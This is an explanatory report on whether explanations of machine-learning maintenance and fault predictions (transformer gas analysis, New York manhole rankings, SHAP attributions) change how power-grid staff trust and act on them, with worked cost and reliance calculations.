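# Do explanations change how power grid operators trust and use AI maintenance and fault predictions?

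## Maintenance predictions, explanations and the measurement of trust

Electric utilities maintain large numbers of ageing transformers, cables, overhead lines and circuit breakers. Traditionally, they service each item on a fixed schedule or repair it after it breaks. With predictive maintenance, they service equipment when data suggest it is likely to fail, and they increasingly estimate that likelihood using machine learning, software that finds patterns in past records. A person still has to decide whether to send a crew, and many of the models are too complicated for that person to see how they produced a result. Developers therefore often attach an explanation, such as a list of the readings that raised the estimated risk. They hope this will help staff act on correct predictions more often and reject wrong ones. Few researchers have tested this on people who work on a grid, so much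 of the evidence comes from related kinds of work.

### What the models predict and who acts on it

Many of these systems perform fault detection and diagnosis, which means they detect when equipment is behaving abnormally and identify what is wrong. Others forecast how long the equipment will last. Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, distinguish between anomalies, faults and failures. An anomaly is any marked departure from normal behaviour, a fault is a departure beyond what is acceptable, and a failure is a fault that permanently stops the equipment from doing its job. For example, a transformer that runs unusually warm during a heat wave shows an anomaly but may have no fault.

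Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, can last up to 60 years. Most large ones contain insulating oil, and as the oil breaks down it gives off gases such as hydrogen and acetylene. Laboratories measure the dissolved gases, and the mixture indicates the type of fault. *Power Transformer Health Index and Life Span Assessment* (Zahra, Imdad and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers combine such tests with inspections and operating history into a single health score, which helps them decide whether to maintain, refurbish or replace the transformer before it fails.

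Cables pose a similar choice but are harder to inspect because they lie underground. The United Kingdom has about 130,000 km of cable at 11 kV alone, according to *GridForge* (2026), a benchmark for cable-failure prediction, and replacing a cable after it fails costs much more than planned replacement because it requires an emergency excavation. *Assessing Maintenance of Medium Voltage Cable Networks Under Time-Varying Loading* (2026) compares running each cable until it fails with replacing it once its health score falls to a set threshold. Circuit breakers, the switches that cut the current when a fault occurs, have their own literature, including *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025).

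When a power line fails, operators also have to find where the fault is. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), lists detecting and locating line faults among utilities' uses of AI, along with forecasting which transformers are likely to overload or fail in a coming heat wave. According to the trade publication Enlit's report on a 2025 International Energy Agency study, outages could be 30 to 50% shorter when AI pinpoints a fault quickly.

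The grid staff who may act on these predictions and explanations have different amounts of time to do so. A control-room operator may have minutes to reroute power or switch a line off. A maintenance engineer may have days to order an oil test or an inspection, which a field crew then carries out. An asset manager plans replacements over years. In *Scalable Geospatial Machine Learning for Power-Line Asset Risk*, Sokolovsky, Merai and colleagues (2026) estimate the yearly probability that vegetation or lightning will make each piece of equipment fail at SA Power Networks, an Australian utility. Planners can use the resulting ranking to decide where to inspect, trim trees or reinforce equipment. The paper evaluates the models' predictions but does not test whether they help planners make better decisions.

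That omission is common, and Pashami and colleagues think it matters. They argue that the value of predictive maintenance depends much less on the accuracy of the alerts than on what operators do in response, though they do not measure this in their position paper. "Much less" is probably too strong, since good staff cannot make up for alerts that are no better than chance, but even accurate alerts prevent nothing if nobody acts on them.

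### Kinds of explanation

Suppose that a model flags a transformer. Feature importance tells the engineer how much each input contributed to the alert: acetylene most, load a little, age hardly at all. The most common method of this kind is SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs by their average contribution. Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, a survey of 102 papers that shares its main title with the position paper by Pashami and colleagues, found SHAP to be by far the most used method. (Power lines appear only once in the survey's list of datasets, which gives an idea of how little of this research concerns grids.)

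A rule-based explanation has the form "if these readings pass these thresholds, then this fault". An example-based explanation shows earlier transformers with similar readings and what happened to them. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result, for instance that the model would not have raised an alert if the acetylene level had been half as high. A text explanation gives the reasons in sentences. Language models now often write such text from the output of the other methods. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that does this to help people check security alerts about drones.

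Explanations can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, describing how the model behaves in general. The Australian study gives a global explanation, in which voltage, distance to water and overhanging trees had the most influence on predicted vegetation failures. This helps an asset manager judge whether the model makes engineering sense, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding about one pole, where the general pattern may not apply.

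### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

John Lee and Katrina See's widely used definition describes trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, uses a five-part questionnaire for grid operators. They rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that the system performs consistently, that it is accurate, that they can understand it, that it will do well in untested situations, and that they like working with it. These ratings all measure perceptions, and the system's actual accuracy may be quite different.

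Reliance is what a person does with a system's advice, and researchers measure it by the person's decisions. People may rely on a system more or less than their trust in it would suggest. An engineer may distrust a model but still follow its alert because an oil test is cheap. Another may think highly of the same model but reject one alert because she knows the sensor is broken.

Underuse means rejecting or ignoring correct advice, or not consulting a system that would help. Overreliance means following wrong advice. In maintenance, overreliance can mean a wasted trip after a false alarm. More dangerously, an engineer who has noticed something odd about a transformer may drop the matter because the model rates the unit as healthy.

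Trust calibration is how well a person's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches the system's reliability. People can be calibrated overall, when their general confidence fits the system's record, or case by case, when they follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Overall calibration is easier, but it does not help an engineer decide which of today's alerts to believe.

Questionnaires can be a weak guide to behaviour. In an experiment with advice from an AI system, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated reliance and how often they followed the advice, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with behavioural measures and concluded that impressions such as trust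 and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice. The participants in 20 of those studies were novices, so the review leaves open whether an experienced engineer's stated trust would be a better guide.

### Two measures of reliance

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that how often people agree with a system is a flawed measure of reliance, because they may have already reached the same answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. This definition isolates the influence of the advice but does not distinguish good influence from bad.

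Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, make that distinction. Participants first judge a case alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. When the first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is correct, four outcomes are possible:

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Follows the advice | Error corrected |
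| Wrong | Correct | Keeps the first judgement | Underuse |
| Correct | Wrong | Keeps the first judgement | Correct judgement kept |
| Correct | Wrong | Follows the advice | Overreliance |

Two shares summarise the outcomes. The first, which Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance, is the share of initially wrong judgements that people correct after correct advice:

errors corrected ÷ (errors corrected + cases of underuse)

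The other, relative self-reliance, is the share of initially correct judgements that people keep after wrong advice:

correct judgements kept ÷ (correct judgements kept + cases of overreliance)

An engineer who wrongly passes ten transformers as healthy, receives a correct alert for each, and changes her mind about four scores 0.4 on the first measure. Someone who follows all advice scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while someone who ignores all advice scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. An explanation that only makes a system more persuasive will raise the first score and lower the second. An explanation that helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice will raise at least one score without lowering the other.

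Higher trust alone is not a success, because it can lead people to follow more incorrect advice as well as more correct advice. Reliance can also change while trust scores hardly move. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a model. Highlighting the words that were important to the model's prediction raised the share of errors that participants corrected from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result at the edge of statistical significance. The share of correct judgements they kept did not change significantly (71.9% without explanations, 69.5% with them). Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so measuring only trust would have shown no benefit.

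Nguyen and colleagues found that people given explanations were more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the system's advice was wrong, a change that trust scores also did not reflect. Their 57 participants, who had some experience with AI but were not grid staff, each checked 20 alerts, and the system was right on 14 of them. One group saw no explanations, one used a dashboard of charts, and one could question a chat assistant. The share of correct judgements that participants kept after wrong advice was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chat. Yet the dashboard and chat groups reported almost the same trust (4.20 and 4.23). Each participant saw only six wrong alerts, so the individual scores are rough, but the differences between the groups are large.

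The results of the same experiment look more favorable when measured by accuracy, which rose from 0.62 without explanations to 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with the chat. But a participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70, so most of the improvement could have come from agreeing more often with a system that was usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder case. Text explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on whether participants followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. Following advice more often, regardless of whether it is correct, improves decisions only while the system is right more often than wrong.

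The type of explanation can also affect how people rely on AI. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw similar examples corrected more of their errors than those who saw only feature importance, but kept fewer of their correct judgements than those who saw no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of both effects is uncertain.

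Both measures require a known correct answer and a first judgement made without advice. Laboratory studies can arrange both, but in a utility the alert often comes before anyone has made a judgement, and the correct answer may never be known. If a crew repairs a transformer that the model flagged, nobody can observe whether it would have failed without the repair. The Pacific Northwest researchers describe this as a major difficulty in scoring preventive actions on a grid.

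### What a decision is worth

Neither measure accounts for cost, and in maintenance the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. In a hypothetical example, a utility has 1,000 transformers, of which 20 will fail this year. A model flags 50 transformers, 15 of them correctly. An inspection costs 2,000 and always prevents failure, while a failure costs 200,000.

| What the utility inspects | Inspections | Failures prevented | Failures left | Total cost |
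|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4.00 million |
| Every transformer | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 2.00 million |
| All 50 alerts | 50 | 15 | 5 | 1.10 million |
| 20 alerts chosen at random | 20 | 6 | 14 | 2.84 million |
| 20 well-chosen alerts | 20 | 14 | 6 | 1.24 million |

Suppose that staff who see only the alerts pick 20 at random, and that good explanations enable them to pick the 20 in the last row. The explanations save 1.6 million. The staff also appear to judge advice very well, since they act on 14 of the 15 correct alerts and reject 29 of the 35 false ones, for 43 correct decisions out of 50. Inspecting everything on the list would produce only 15 correct decisions, but it would cost the utility 140,000 less than following the staff's choices.

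An inspection costs 2,000 and saves 200,000 if it prevents a failure, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 1%. The 30 alerts that the selective staff reject still contain one real failure, so each has a 3.3% chance of being real. Inspecting all 30 would cost 60,000 and save 200,000. The chance of failure is about 0.5% for each of the 950 transformers without an alert, so inspecting them is not worthwhile without some other reason.

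An engineer's trust can be well calibrated and still lead to an expensive mistake. Seventy per cent of the alerts are false, so she is right to expect any given alert to be wrong, but she should not ignore the alerts for that reason. Rejecting a correct alert loses 198,000 and following a false one loses 2,000, so one case of underuse costs as much as 99 wasted inspections. Researchers have paid more attention to overreliance, which 13 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis measured, while 8 measured underuse. Overreliance is also expensive here when the model fails to raise an alert. The model overlooks five transformers that will fail, and an engineer who suspects one of them but does not pursue it also loses the utility 198,000.

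The result changes when crews are scarce. If the utility can manage only 20 inspections, it cannot act on every alert, and choosing well rather than at random is worth the full 1.6 million. Such limits are common. Pashami and colleagues note that repairing a wind turbine requires staff, spare parts, transport and suitable weather at the same time.

Costly outages have a similar effect. Suppose staff must take a transformer out of service to examine it, which raises the cost of each examination from 2,000 to 50,000. An examination is then worth its cost only if the chance of failure is above 25%. Acting on all 50 alerts costs 3.5 million in total, while acting on the 20 well-chosen ones costs 2.2 million. If the other figures stay the same, following every alert is cheaper only when an examination costs less than about 6,700. Above that, staff who can tell good alerts from bad ones save the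 utility money.

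## How electric utilities use maintenance predictions and why some go unused

An ignored alert can cost a utility far more than a wasted inspection, so it would help to know how often staff ignore correct alerts. The best-documented case, a project to predict manhole fires in New York, produced detailed figures on how accurate its predictions were but none on how often engineers acted on them. Staff of three American utilities who discussed trust in AI at a 2026 conference gave no such figures either. None of these accounts compares how often staff act on predictions with and without explanations. They do suggest why some predictions go unused, and a lack of explanation is only one of the reasons.

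### New York's manhole rankings

Con Edison, the utility that serves New York City, has low-voltage cables under every street, some of them installed before 1930. The insulation breaks down over years and can catch fire, sending smoke or flames out of the manholes. If gas builds up under a solid cover, the manhole can explode. Con Edison began preventive inspections in 2004 and, at about the same time, started working with Columbia University researchers to predict which manholes were most at risk. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) describes the work as the first major effort to use analytics for preventive maintenance of a distribution grid.

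Con Edison had not designed its records for prediction. For Manhattan alone, the researchers had to match more than 220,000 cable records to 53,000 manholes. Their best evidence about past incidents came from over 150,000 "trouble tickets" that dispatchers typed while directing repairs. Dispatchers wrote "service box" in at least 38 ways, and at first the researchers could not read the tickets and did not trust them. Steve Ierome, an experienced Con Edison engineer, believed that minor incidents were warning signs of serious ones, and the researchers confirmed this from the tickets. A manhole's past incidents became one of the model's most influential inputs, along with the number and age of its cables.

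The model gave each manhole a score by adding up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

risk score = (weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2) + …

The inputs included the number of serious events that had started in the manhole and the number of its cables dating from the 1930s. To set the weights, the researchers compared manholes that had a serious event in the following year with manholes that did not. They penalized the model more the higher it scored a harmless manhole relative to a dangerous one. The penalty was especially steep for harmless manholes near the top of the list, where mistakes would waste the most inspections.

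A weighted sum is relatively easy to explain because each input adds exactly its value times its weight to the score, whereas developers often have to approximate these contributions in more complicated models. Even so, the New York model had hundreds of inputs, so a complete list of contributions would have been too long for an engineer to use.

Con Edison tested the rankings by withholding recent records from the researchers. In the Bronx, 18 of 27,212 manholes had a serious event in 2009. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, report how many of the 18 were in the top 10% and top 20% of the list, which gives the following rates:

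| Part of the ranked list | Manholes | Serious events in 2009 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2,721 | 8 | 1 in 340 |
| Next 10% | 2,721 | 2 | 1 in 1,360 |
| Remaining 80% | 21,770 | 8 | 1 in 2,720 |

A random list would have put about two of the 18 events in the top tenth, so the ranking did much better than chance. With so few events, though, the top tenth could plausibly capture anywhere from about 20% to 70% of events in the long run.

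The rates also suggest why staff might doubt a good ranking. An inspector who visited 100 manholes from the top tenth would have roughly a 75% chance of visiting none that would have a serious event that year. Inspectors often find damaged cables, which gives them other feedback, but they would need to see thousands of manholes to learn from experience that the ranking predicted fires. Rudin and colleagues report that before the project, many Con Edison engineers did not think such prediction was realistic.

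### What Con Edison wanted from the model

According to *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009), Con Edison wanted the model to be accurate and intuitive. Rudin and colleagues write that both the researchers and the company's engineers had to be able to verify every step, and that black-box models were "not useful nor convincing" with data this complex. Con Edison employees were among the co-authors, so this is probably a fair account of what the company wanted. But it is the project team's own account, and the team did not survey the engineers or measure their trust.

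To meet the demand for something intuitive, the team built a tool that Con Edison staff called the "report card". It gathers the records on one manhole into a single document. Previously, investigating a manhole had taken days and produced an incomplete picture. The published example, from Manhattan's Chinatown, lists 14 incidents between 1996 and 2009, ten of which started in that manhole. It also lists five inspections, most of which led to repairs, and cables dating from 1931 to 2004.

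The example gives an engineer the information to judge the manhole herself and compare her conclusion with the ranking. Unlike feature importance, it does not show how much each record added to the score, but it may be better for catching certain errors. Dispatchers sometimes mistyped manhole numbers, and several manholes could share the same type and number, so the model could attribute a fire to the wrong one. An engineer who knows the street might notice this in a list of incidents. A chart showing that "past incidents" contributed heavily would look the same whether or not the incidents belonged to that manhole.

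Radeva and colleagues also used the report card to improve the model by removing outliers and misleadingly predictive inputs. One misleading input was the proportion of neutral cables, which normally carry no current. Crews often installed more of them after a serious event, and the company's records showed only the latest layout. A high proportion was therefore a sign that a manhole had already had a fire, and the researchers could not use it to predict the next one. Engineers who can see a model's inputs can catch such mistakes before anyone has to decide whether to trust the output.

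### Effects on maintenance

Con Edison used the rankings to target inspections and to decide where to replace solid manhole covers with vented ones, which let gas escape. Rudin and colleagues estimate that urgent repairs reduced incidents of all kinds by 25% among the 5,000 manholes the model ranked as most vulnerable. They compared similar manholes, so unmeasured differences between them may account for some of the reduction. The estimate covers only the effect of the repairs, so it can't be used to tell whether engineers chose different manholes because of the ranking, or whether the report cards made them more willing to follow it.

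The researchers write that controlled experiments were impossible because the grid needs continual maintenance. That is a good reason not to withhold repairs from a control group, but Con Edison could have tested the report cards without doing so. It could have attached them to a random half of the top-ranked manholes and compared how often engineers ordered inspections with and without them.

Some of the work that inspectors recommended was delayed by the time and expense of repairs rather than by a lack of trust. Major jobs, such as enlarging a manhole or rearranging its cables, went on a waiting list. Among the 5,000 most vulnerable manholes, those that needed such work were more than one and a half times as vulnerable to serious events as similar manholes that did not. The model and the inspectors had both identified these manholes as problems.

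The project's work on feeders, the larger cables that supply each neighbourhood, showed that a ranking may not be what a planner needs. Asset managers often compare replacements by how many days of reliability each one adds, which a ranked list does not show. The team therefore also estimated the average time between failures. In one example from a prototype planning tool, replacing 34 old cable sections on a Brooklyn feeder for about 650,000 dollars would raise this average from 140 to 192 days. An asset manager can compare that gain with other uses of the money, but even a very good explanation of why the feeder ranked tenth would not let her do so.

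The clearest change in practice was in how Con Edison tested its feeders. The company used to stress them with high-voltage direct current so that weak spots would fail during a test rather than in service. Researchers compared the tested feeders with untested ones that the company had rated as equally weak, and the tested feeders did no better. Con Edison then switched to modified and alternating-current tests. Rudin and colleagues present this as a case of unnecessary maintenance, but it also suggests that a utility may change its practice after seeing outcomes compared, without any explanation of an individual prediction.

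### What utilities said in 2026

Con Edison has continued to look for faults before they cause fires. By 2019, its crews were placing wireless sensors in manholes to detect heat and gases (Con Edison, 2019). In 2026, the company told the trade publication Utility Dive that it uses AI to find potential equipment problems early and improve inspections, but it did not describe how staff respond to the results.

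Other utilities have said more about what makes staff trust AI. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* covers a 2026 conference panel with staff from Dominion Energy, Duquesne Light and Southern Company. Matthew Rogers, who oversees transmission line inspections at Dominion, said AI results have to appear in the mapping and asset management systems that employees already use. Mike Kerrigan, who evaluates new technology at Southern, said employees adopt AI when they achieve more with it than either could alone.

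Erin Henley of Duquesne Light, who works on the company's drone programme, said trust depends on "repeatability over accuracy". A repeatable system can make the same mistake every time, but people can learn to work around a consistent mistake. If an image system always mistakes bird droppings for a cracked insulator, crews will soon know to check for droppings. When similar photographs produce different results for no visible reason, crews' past experience with the system doesn't help them much in judging the next alert. Repeatability could therefore improve trust calibration as well as trust, if crews find out which alerts were wrong.

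The panel also stressed explanations, especially for inspections, where a utility needs to understand why a system flagged a defect before it sends a crew. T&D World attributes this view to the panel as a whole, but the person it quotes in favour of explainable AI is the moderator, Vikhyat Chaudhry, a co-founder of the vendor Buzz Solutions. It quotes the three utility employees on other matters. These are all opinions given at a public event by managers and technology specialists, who may not decide on individual alerts themselves.

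Utilities may also hold back because they cannot reconstruct what a system did. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to prioritise maintenance, but that uneven results and results nobody can audit limit wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not establish later what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Explanations would solve only part of this problem. A SHAP chart might show an engineer why a model flagged a transformer, but an auditor reviewing the alert two years later would also need the original readings, the model version and a record of who decided what.

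On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into the use of AI by electric, gas and water utilities. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission gave the utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. Its stated concerns include transparency, false output, bias, cyberattacks and brittleness. The inquiry starts with the utilities' own descriptions of what they do, although the press has called it an audit. A list of uses will show where utilities apply predictions, but a regulator would have to ask separately how often staff act on them.

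### Doubts that an explanation could resolve

Interviews in other professions explain more fully why people avoid AI tools. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 interviews in the United States about medicine, law, journalism, and public health and welfare. The participants were practitioners or researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. None worked for a utility, and they described their views and experience, so the study did not measure decisions.

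Seven of the 16 said that AI decisions were more opaque than human ones and that the lack of explanations made mistakes harder to identify. One gave the example of a defence lawyer, who could cross-examine an expert witness about a client's chance of reoffending but cannot question a computer-generated risk score.

A maintenance engineer who receives an alert with no explanation has a similar problem. If she learns that the alert depends mostly on one temperature reading, she can check the sensor. If it depends on an old fault, she can look up whether a crew has repaired it. An explanation could help in both cases because it points to something she can check and the model may have got wrong. It is less useful when she has no independent information, since she can then judge only whether the reasons sound plausible.

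Some participants preferred chatbots to systems that give a single recommendation, because they could ask follow-up questions as they would with a colleague. This preference does not show that conversation leads to better decisions. In the drone-security experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the chat group abandoned correct judgements most often.

### Obstacles that an explanation leaves in place

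Yu and colleagues distinguish reliance from adoption, which means choosing to consult a system regularly. Most experiments on explanations study reliance, because their participants have to look at the advice. At a utility, an engineer may never open the tool, so its explanations cannot affect how she responds to an alert. This is why Rogers's point about integration is important. Putting a plain alert into the system she uses every morning might affect her decisions more than adding a detailed explanation to a separate application.

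False alarms are a harder problem, because an explanation might help an engineer recognise one but does not reduce their number. Suppose she receives 50 alerts a week and 45 are false. Even if the explanations expose every false alarm, she still has to read all 50, and she may reasonably stop reading them. The developers could raise the threshold for an alert, but the model would then miss more failures. Reducing both false alarms and missed failures would require a more accurate model or better data.

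Explanations would not fix a shortage of crews either. They could help a manager decide which manhole should be first on New York's waiting list for major repairs, but they would not shorten the list. Anyone who calculates an acceptance rate should separate alerts that staff rejected from alerts they accepted but could not act on. Otherwise, a utility with too few crews will appear to have a problem with trust.

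Liability could make staff either more or less willing to follow an AI system's advice. One interviewee said that people can justify a human's mistake in various ways, whereas an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain. An engineer might therefore avoid acting on a prediction she could not defend, and a record of the reasons for the prediction could help her. But the same record could count against her if she rejected the alert and the transformer then failed. To protect herself, she might start following every well-documented alert, including those she believed to be wrong. An explanation may change which decision feels safer without settling who is responsible.

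### The fear of looking dependent on AI

People may also reject advice because they think accepting it will look bad. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 freelancers in the United States through the online marketplace Upwork to categorise images. They answered, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Each earned 10 dollars, and the 30% rated highest by a human resources specialist would be offered 20 dollars to repeat the job.

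Almog told workers what this evaluator would see, which varied randomly between groups. For one group, the evaluator saw only how accurate each worker's final answers were. For another, the evaluator also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator couldn't see how often they switched, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could. Their accuracy was 79.1% in the first group and 76.4% in the second.

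The workers whose switching was visible lost accuracy because they followed less advice from a system that was helping them. They did not become better at choosing which advice to follow, and although they spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, those answers were no more accurate. They underused the advice in actual decisions even though they knew the evaluator had been told to look for accuracy in the same AI-assisted task.

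Almog also investigated what the workers feared by letting them choose whether a public review on their profile would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the review would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average. Their fear seems to have been justified, because when Almog rehired workers to rate one another, they penalised three additional uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on choosing an accurate partner.

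A third group of workers learned that the evaluator had been assured of their strong record on the platform, but they still used less AI advice than the group whose switching was private. This matters for utilities because one might expect an engineer with 20 years of experience to worry less about her reputation. The comparison is loose, though, since the freelancers were doing a half-hour job for a stranger. Experienced engineers might feel secure enough to accept help, or they might feel they have more reputation to lose.

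Almog did not test explanations, but they could plausibly help. An engineer who can point to a rising acetylene level can present the decision as her own judgement rather than the computer's. Better record-keeping could have the opposite effect. Logging each alert, the engineer's first opinion and her final decision would give auditors much of the information they now lack, but it would also show her manager how often she changed her mind to agree with the AI. Workers in the private group, whose evaluator saw only their accuracy, used more advice, so a utility could try keeping such logs out of performance reviews and judging staff on results alone. That would be difficult for preventive maintenance, where a manager often cannot tell whether a repaired transformer would have failed.

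## Explaining a transformer or line fault with feature importance and rules

An engineer can justify an inspection by pointing to a rising acetylene level, but only if the model's prediction actually depended on acetylene. Researchers have checked whether explanations correctly identify the inputs behind a prediction, using models of line faults and grid stability. On one test grid, most methods of one common type did no better than random guessing. Even an accurate explanation may not help, because a model can rely on the right gases and still miss a fault that has barely begun to produce them. These studies all tested models on data, and none tested whether explanations changed engineers' decisions.

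### From an oil sample to a diagnosis

Dissolved gas analysis tests a transformer's oil for the gases that faults produce. Moderate overheating produces mainly methane and ethane, while hotter faults produce ethylene. Arcing, in which current jumps through the oil or the paper insulation, produces acetylene. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Transformer Diagnostics* (2003), a guide for power plant staff, ranks this analysis as the most important tool for determining a transformer's condition.

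The laboratory reports each gas in parts per million (ppm), and the engineer who receives the results may have to choose between very different responses. According to Chan, Mohd Nor and Yahaya (2026), in *Development and Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning Model for Fault Diagnosis*, a minor fault typically calls for more frequent sampling, while a major one may require an immediate shutdown. They give readings for four transformers that failed at PETRONAS, the Malaysian oil and gas company. One of these, TR-2, had the following gases in its oil:

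| Gas | What it usually indicates | TR-2 (ppm) | Detection threshold (ppm) | Older IEEE risk level (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | Many kinds of fault | 85 | 100 | 1 |
| Methane | Mild overheating | 62 | 80 | 1 |
| Ethane | Mild to moderate overheating | 8 | 55 | 1 |
| Ethylene | Severe overheating | 64 | 170 | 2 |
| Acetylene | Arcing | 86 | 2 | 4 |

Acetylene is the only gas above the threshold that Chan and colleagues use for it. That threshold is very low because a healthy transformer normally contains almost no acetylene. The last column uses limits from an older guide by the engineering association IEEE. The Bureau of Reclamation reproduces these limits but warns that not everyone accepts them. Acetylene puts TR-2 at the highest level of risk under these limits too.

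Limits on single gases can show that something is wrong, but engineers often identify the type of fault from the ratios between gases. The international standard IEC 60599 uses three ratios, which *Towards Precise Interpretation of Oil Transformers via Novel Combined Techniques* lists as methane to hydrogen, acetylene to ethylene, and ethylene to ethane. Each type of fault has its own range of values. *Discernment of transformer oil stray gassing anomalies using machine learning classification techniques* gives a methane-to-hydrogen ratio below 0.1 as a sign of partial discharge (small sparks that do not cross the whole insulation) and a ratio of 0.1 to 0.5 as a sign of low-energy discharge. For TR-2 the ratio is 62 ÷ 85, or 0.73, so these thresholds rule out both faults.

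An engineer can check such rules by hand, but their boundaries are abrupt and some gas mixtures match no rule. *Probabilistic Prognostics and Health Management of Power Transformers Using Dissolved Gas Analysis* says ratio methods are often inconclusive when a transformer has mixed or developing faults. Many engineers therefore use the Duval triangle, a chart of the relative shares of methane, ethylene and acetylene, with a zone for each type of fault. For TR-2, the shares are 29%, 30% and 41%, which Chan and colleagues report as a diagnosis of high-energy discharge, or powerful arcing. The triangle has no zone for a healthy transformer, so an engineer must decide that there is a fault before using it.

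### A classifier trained on inspected transformers

A machine-learning classifier can learn its own boundaries from past cases. Chan and colleagues used 639 gas records from transformers that had either stayed healthy for a year after the sample or developed a fault that engineers later identified by inspection. The inputs were the five gases in the table, and the output was one of five fault types or "no fault".

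The best method tested, gradient boosting, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. After training on 70% of the records, it classified 78.5% of the rest correctly, compared with 68.1% for the Duval triangle. It misclassified five faulty transformers as healthy, while the triangle misclassified 11. Training on 90% of the records raised its accuracy to 81.25% but left only 64 transformers for testing.

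In *A bi-level machine learning method for fault diagnosis of oil-immersed transformers*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) use one model to detect faults and another to identify them. They apply SHAP to find which inputs matter for each fault type and to improve the models, so the explanations help the developers rather than the engineers who receive the diagnoses.

Chan and colleagues measured feature importance by permutation, which means shuffling the values of one gas among the transformers and measuring how much worse the model performs. Acetylene scored 0.328, ethylene 0.234, methane 0.172, ethane 0.125 and hydrogen 0.094. These scores all match multiples of 1/64 after rounding, so they are probably losses of accuracy on the 64 test transformers. If so, the model made 21 fewer correct diagnoses when acetylene was shuffled and six fewer when hydrogen was shuffled. Methane and ethane differ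 by only three diagnoses, so their order could easily change with another test set.

The ranking matches what engineers know about the gases, which suggests that the model learned something sensible. But the ranking is a global explanation, so it does not show why the model classified TR-2 as it did.

### Dividing one prediction among the gases

SHAP can explain a single prediction. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the change in the prediction. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages the results over every possible order:

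φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is its size, and the sum covers every such set, including the empty one. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction given only the inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

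An invented example with two gases shows the arithmetic:

| Gas readings the model has | Predicted probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Acetylene only | 0.50 |
| Hydrogen only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Acetylene raises the probability by 0.40 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.50) and by 0.50 if it comes after hydrogen (from 0.30 to 0.80). Hydrogen raises it by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes second. There are only two orders, so each counts for half:

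acetylene: ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.45

hydrogen: ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.25

The contributions, 0.45 and 0.25, add up to 0.70, the rise from 0.10 to 0.80. The formula guarantees this match for every prediction, so the contributions would be the same even if an inspection found nothing wrong with the transformer. Readers may take the match as evidence that the prediction is sound, which may partly explain why attributions have misled people in some experiments.

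The contributions also don't include a threshold, so an engineer can see that acetylene added 0.45 but not how far it would have to fall before the alert cleared. The contributions don't identify a physical cause either. Investigators who opened TR-2 found sulphur on the copper winding and its paper insulation. They suspected that copper sulphide had weakened the paper until current arced between two layers of the winding. A SHAP chart could have shown that the model relied on acetylene, which would be a good reason to suspect arcing, but it could not have revealed the sulphur.

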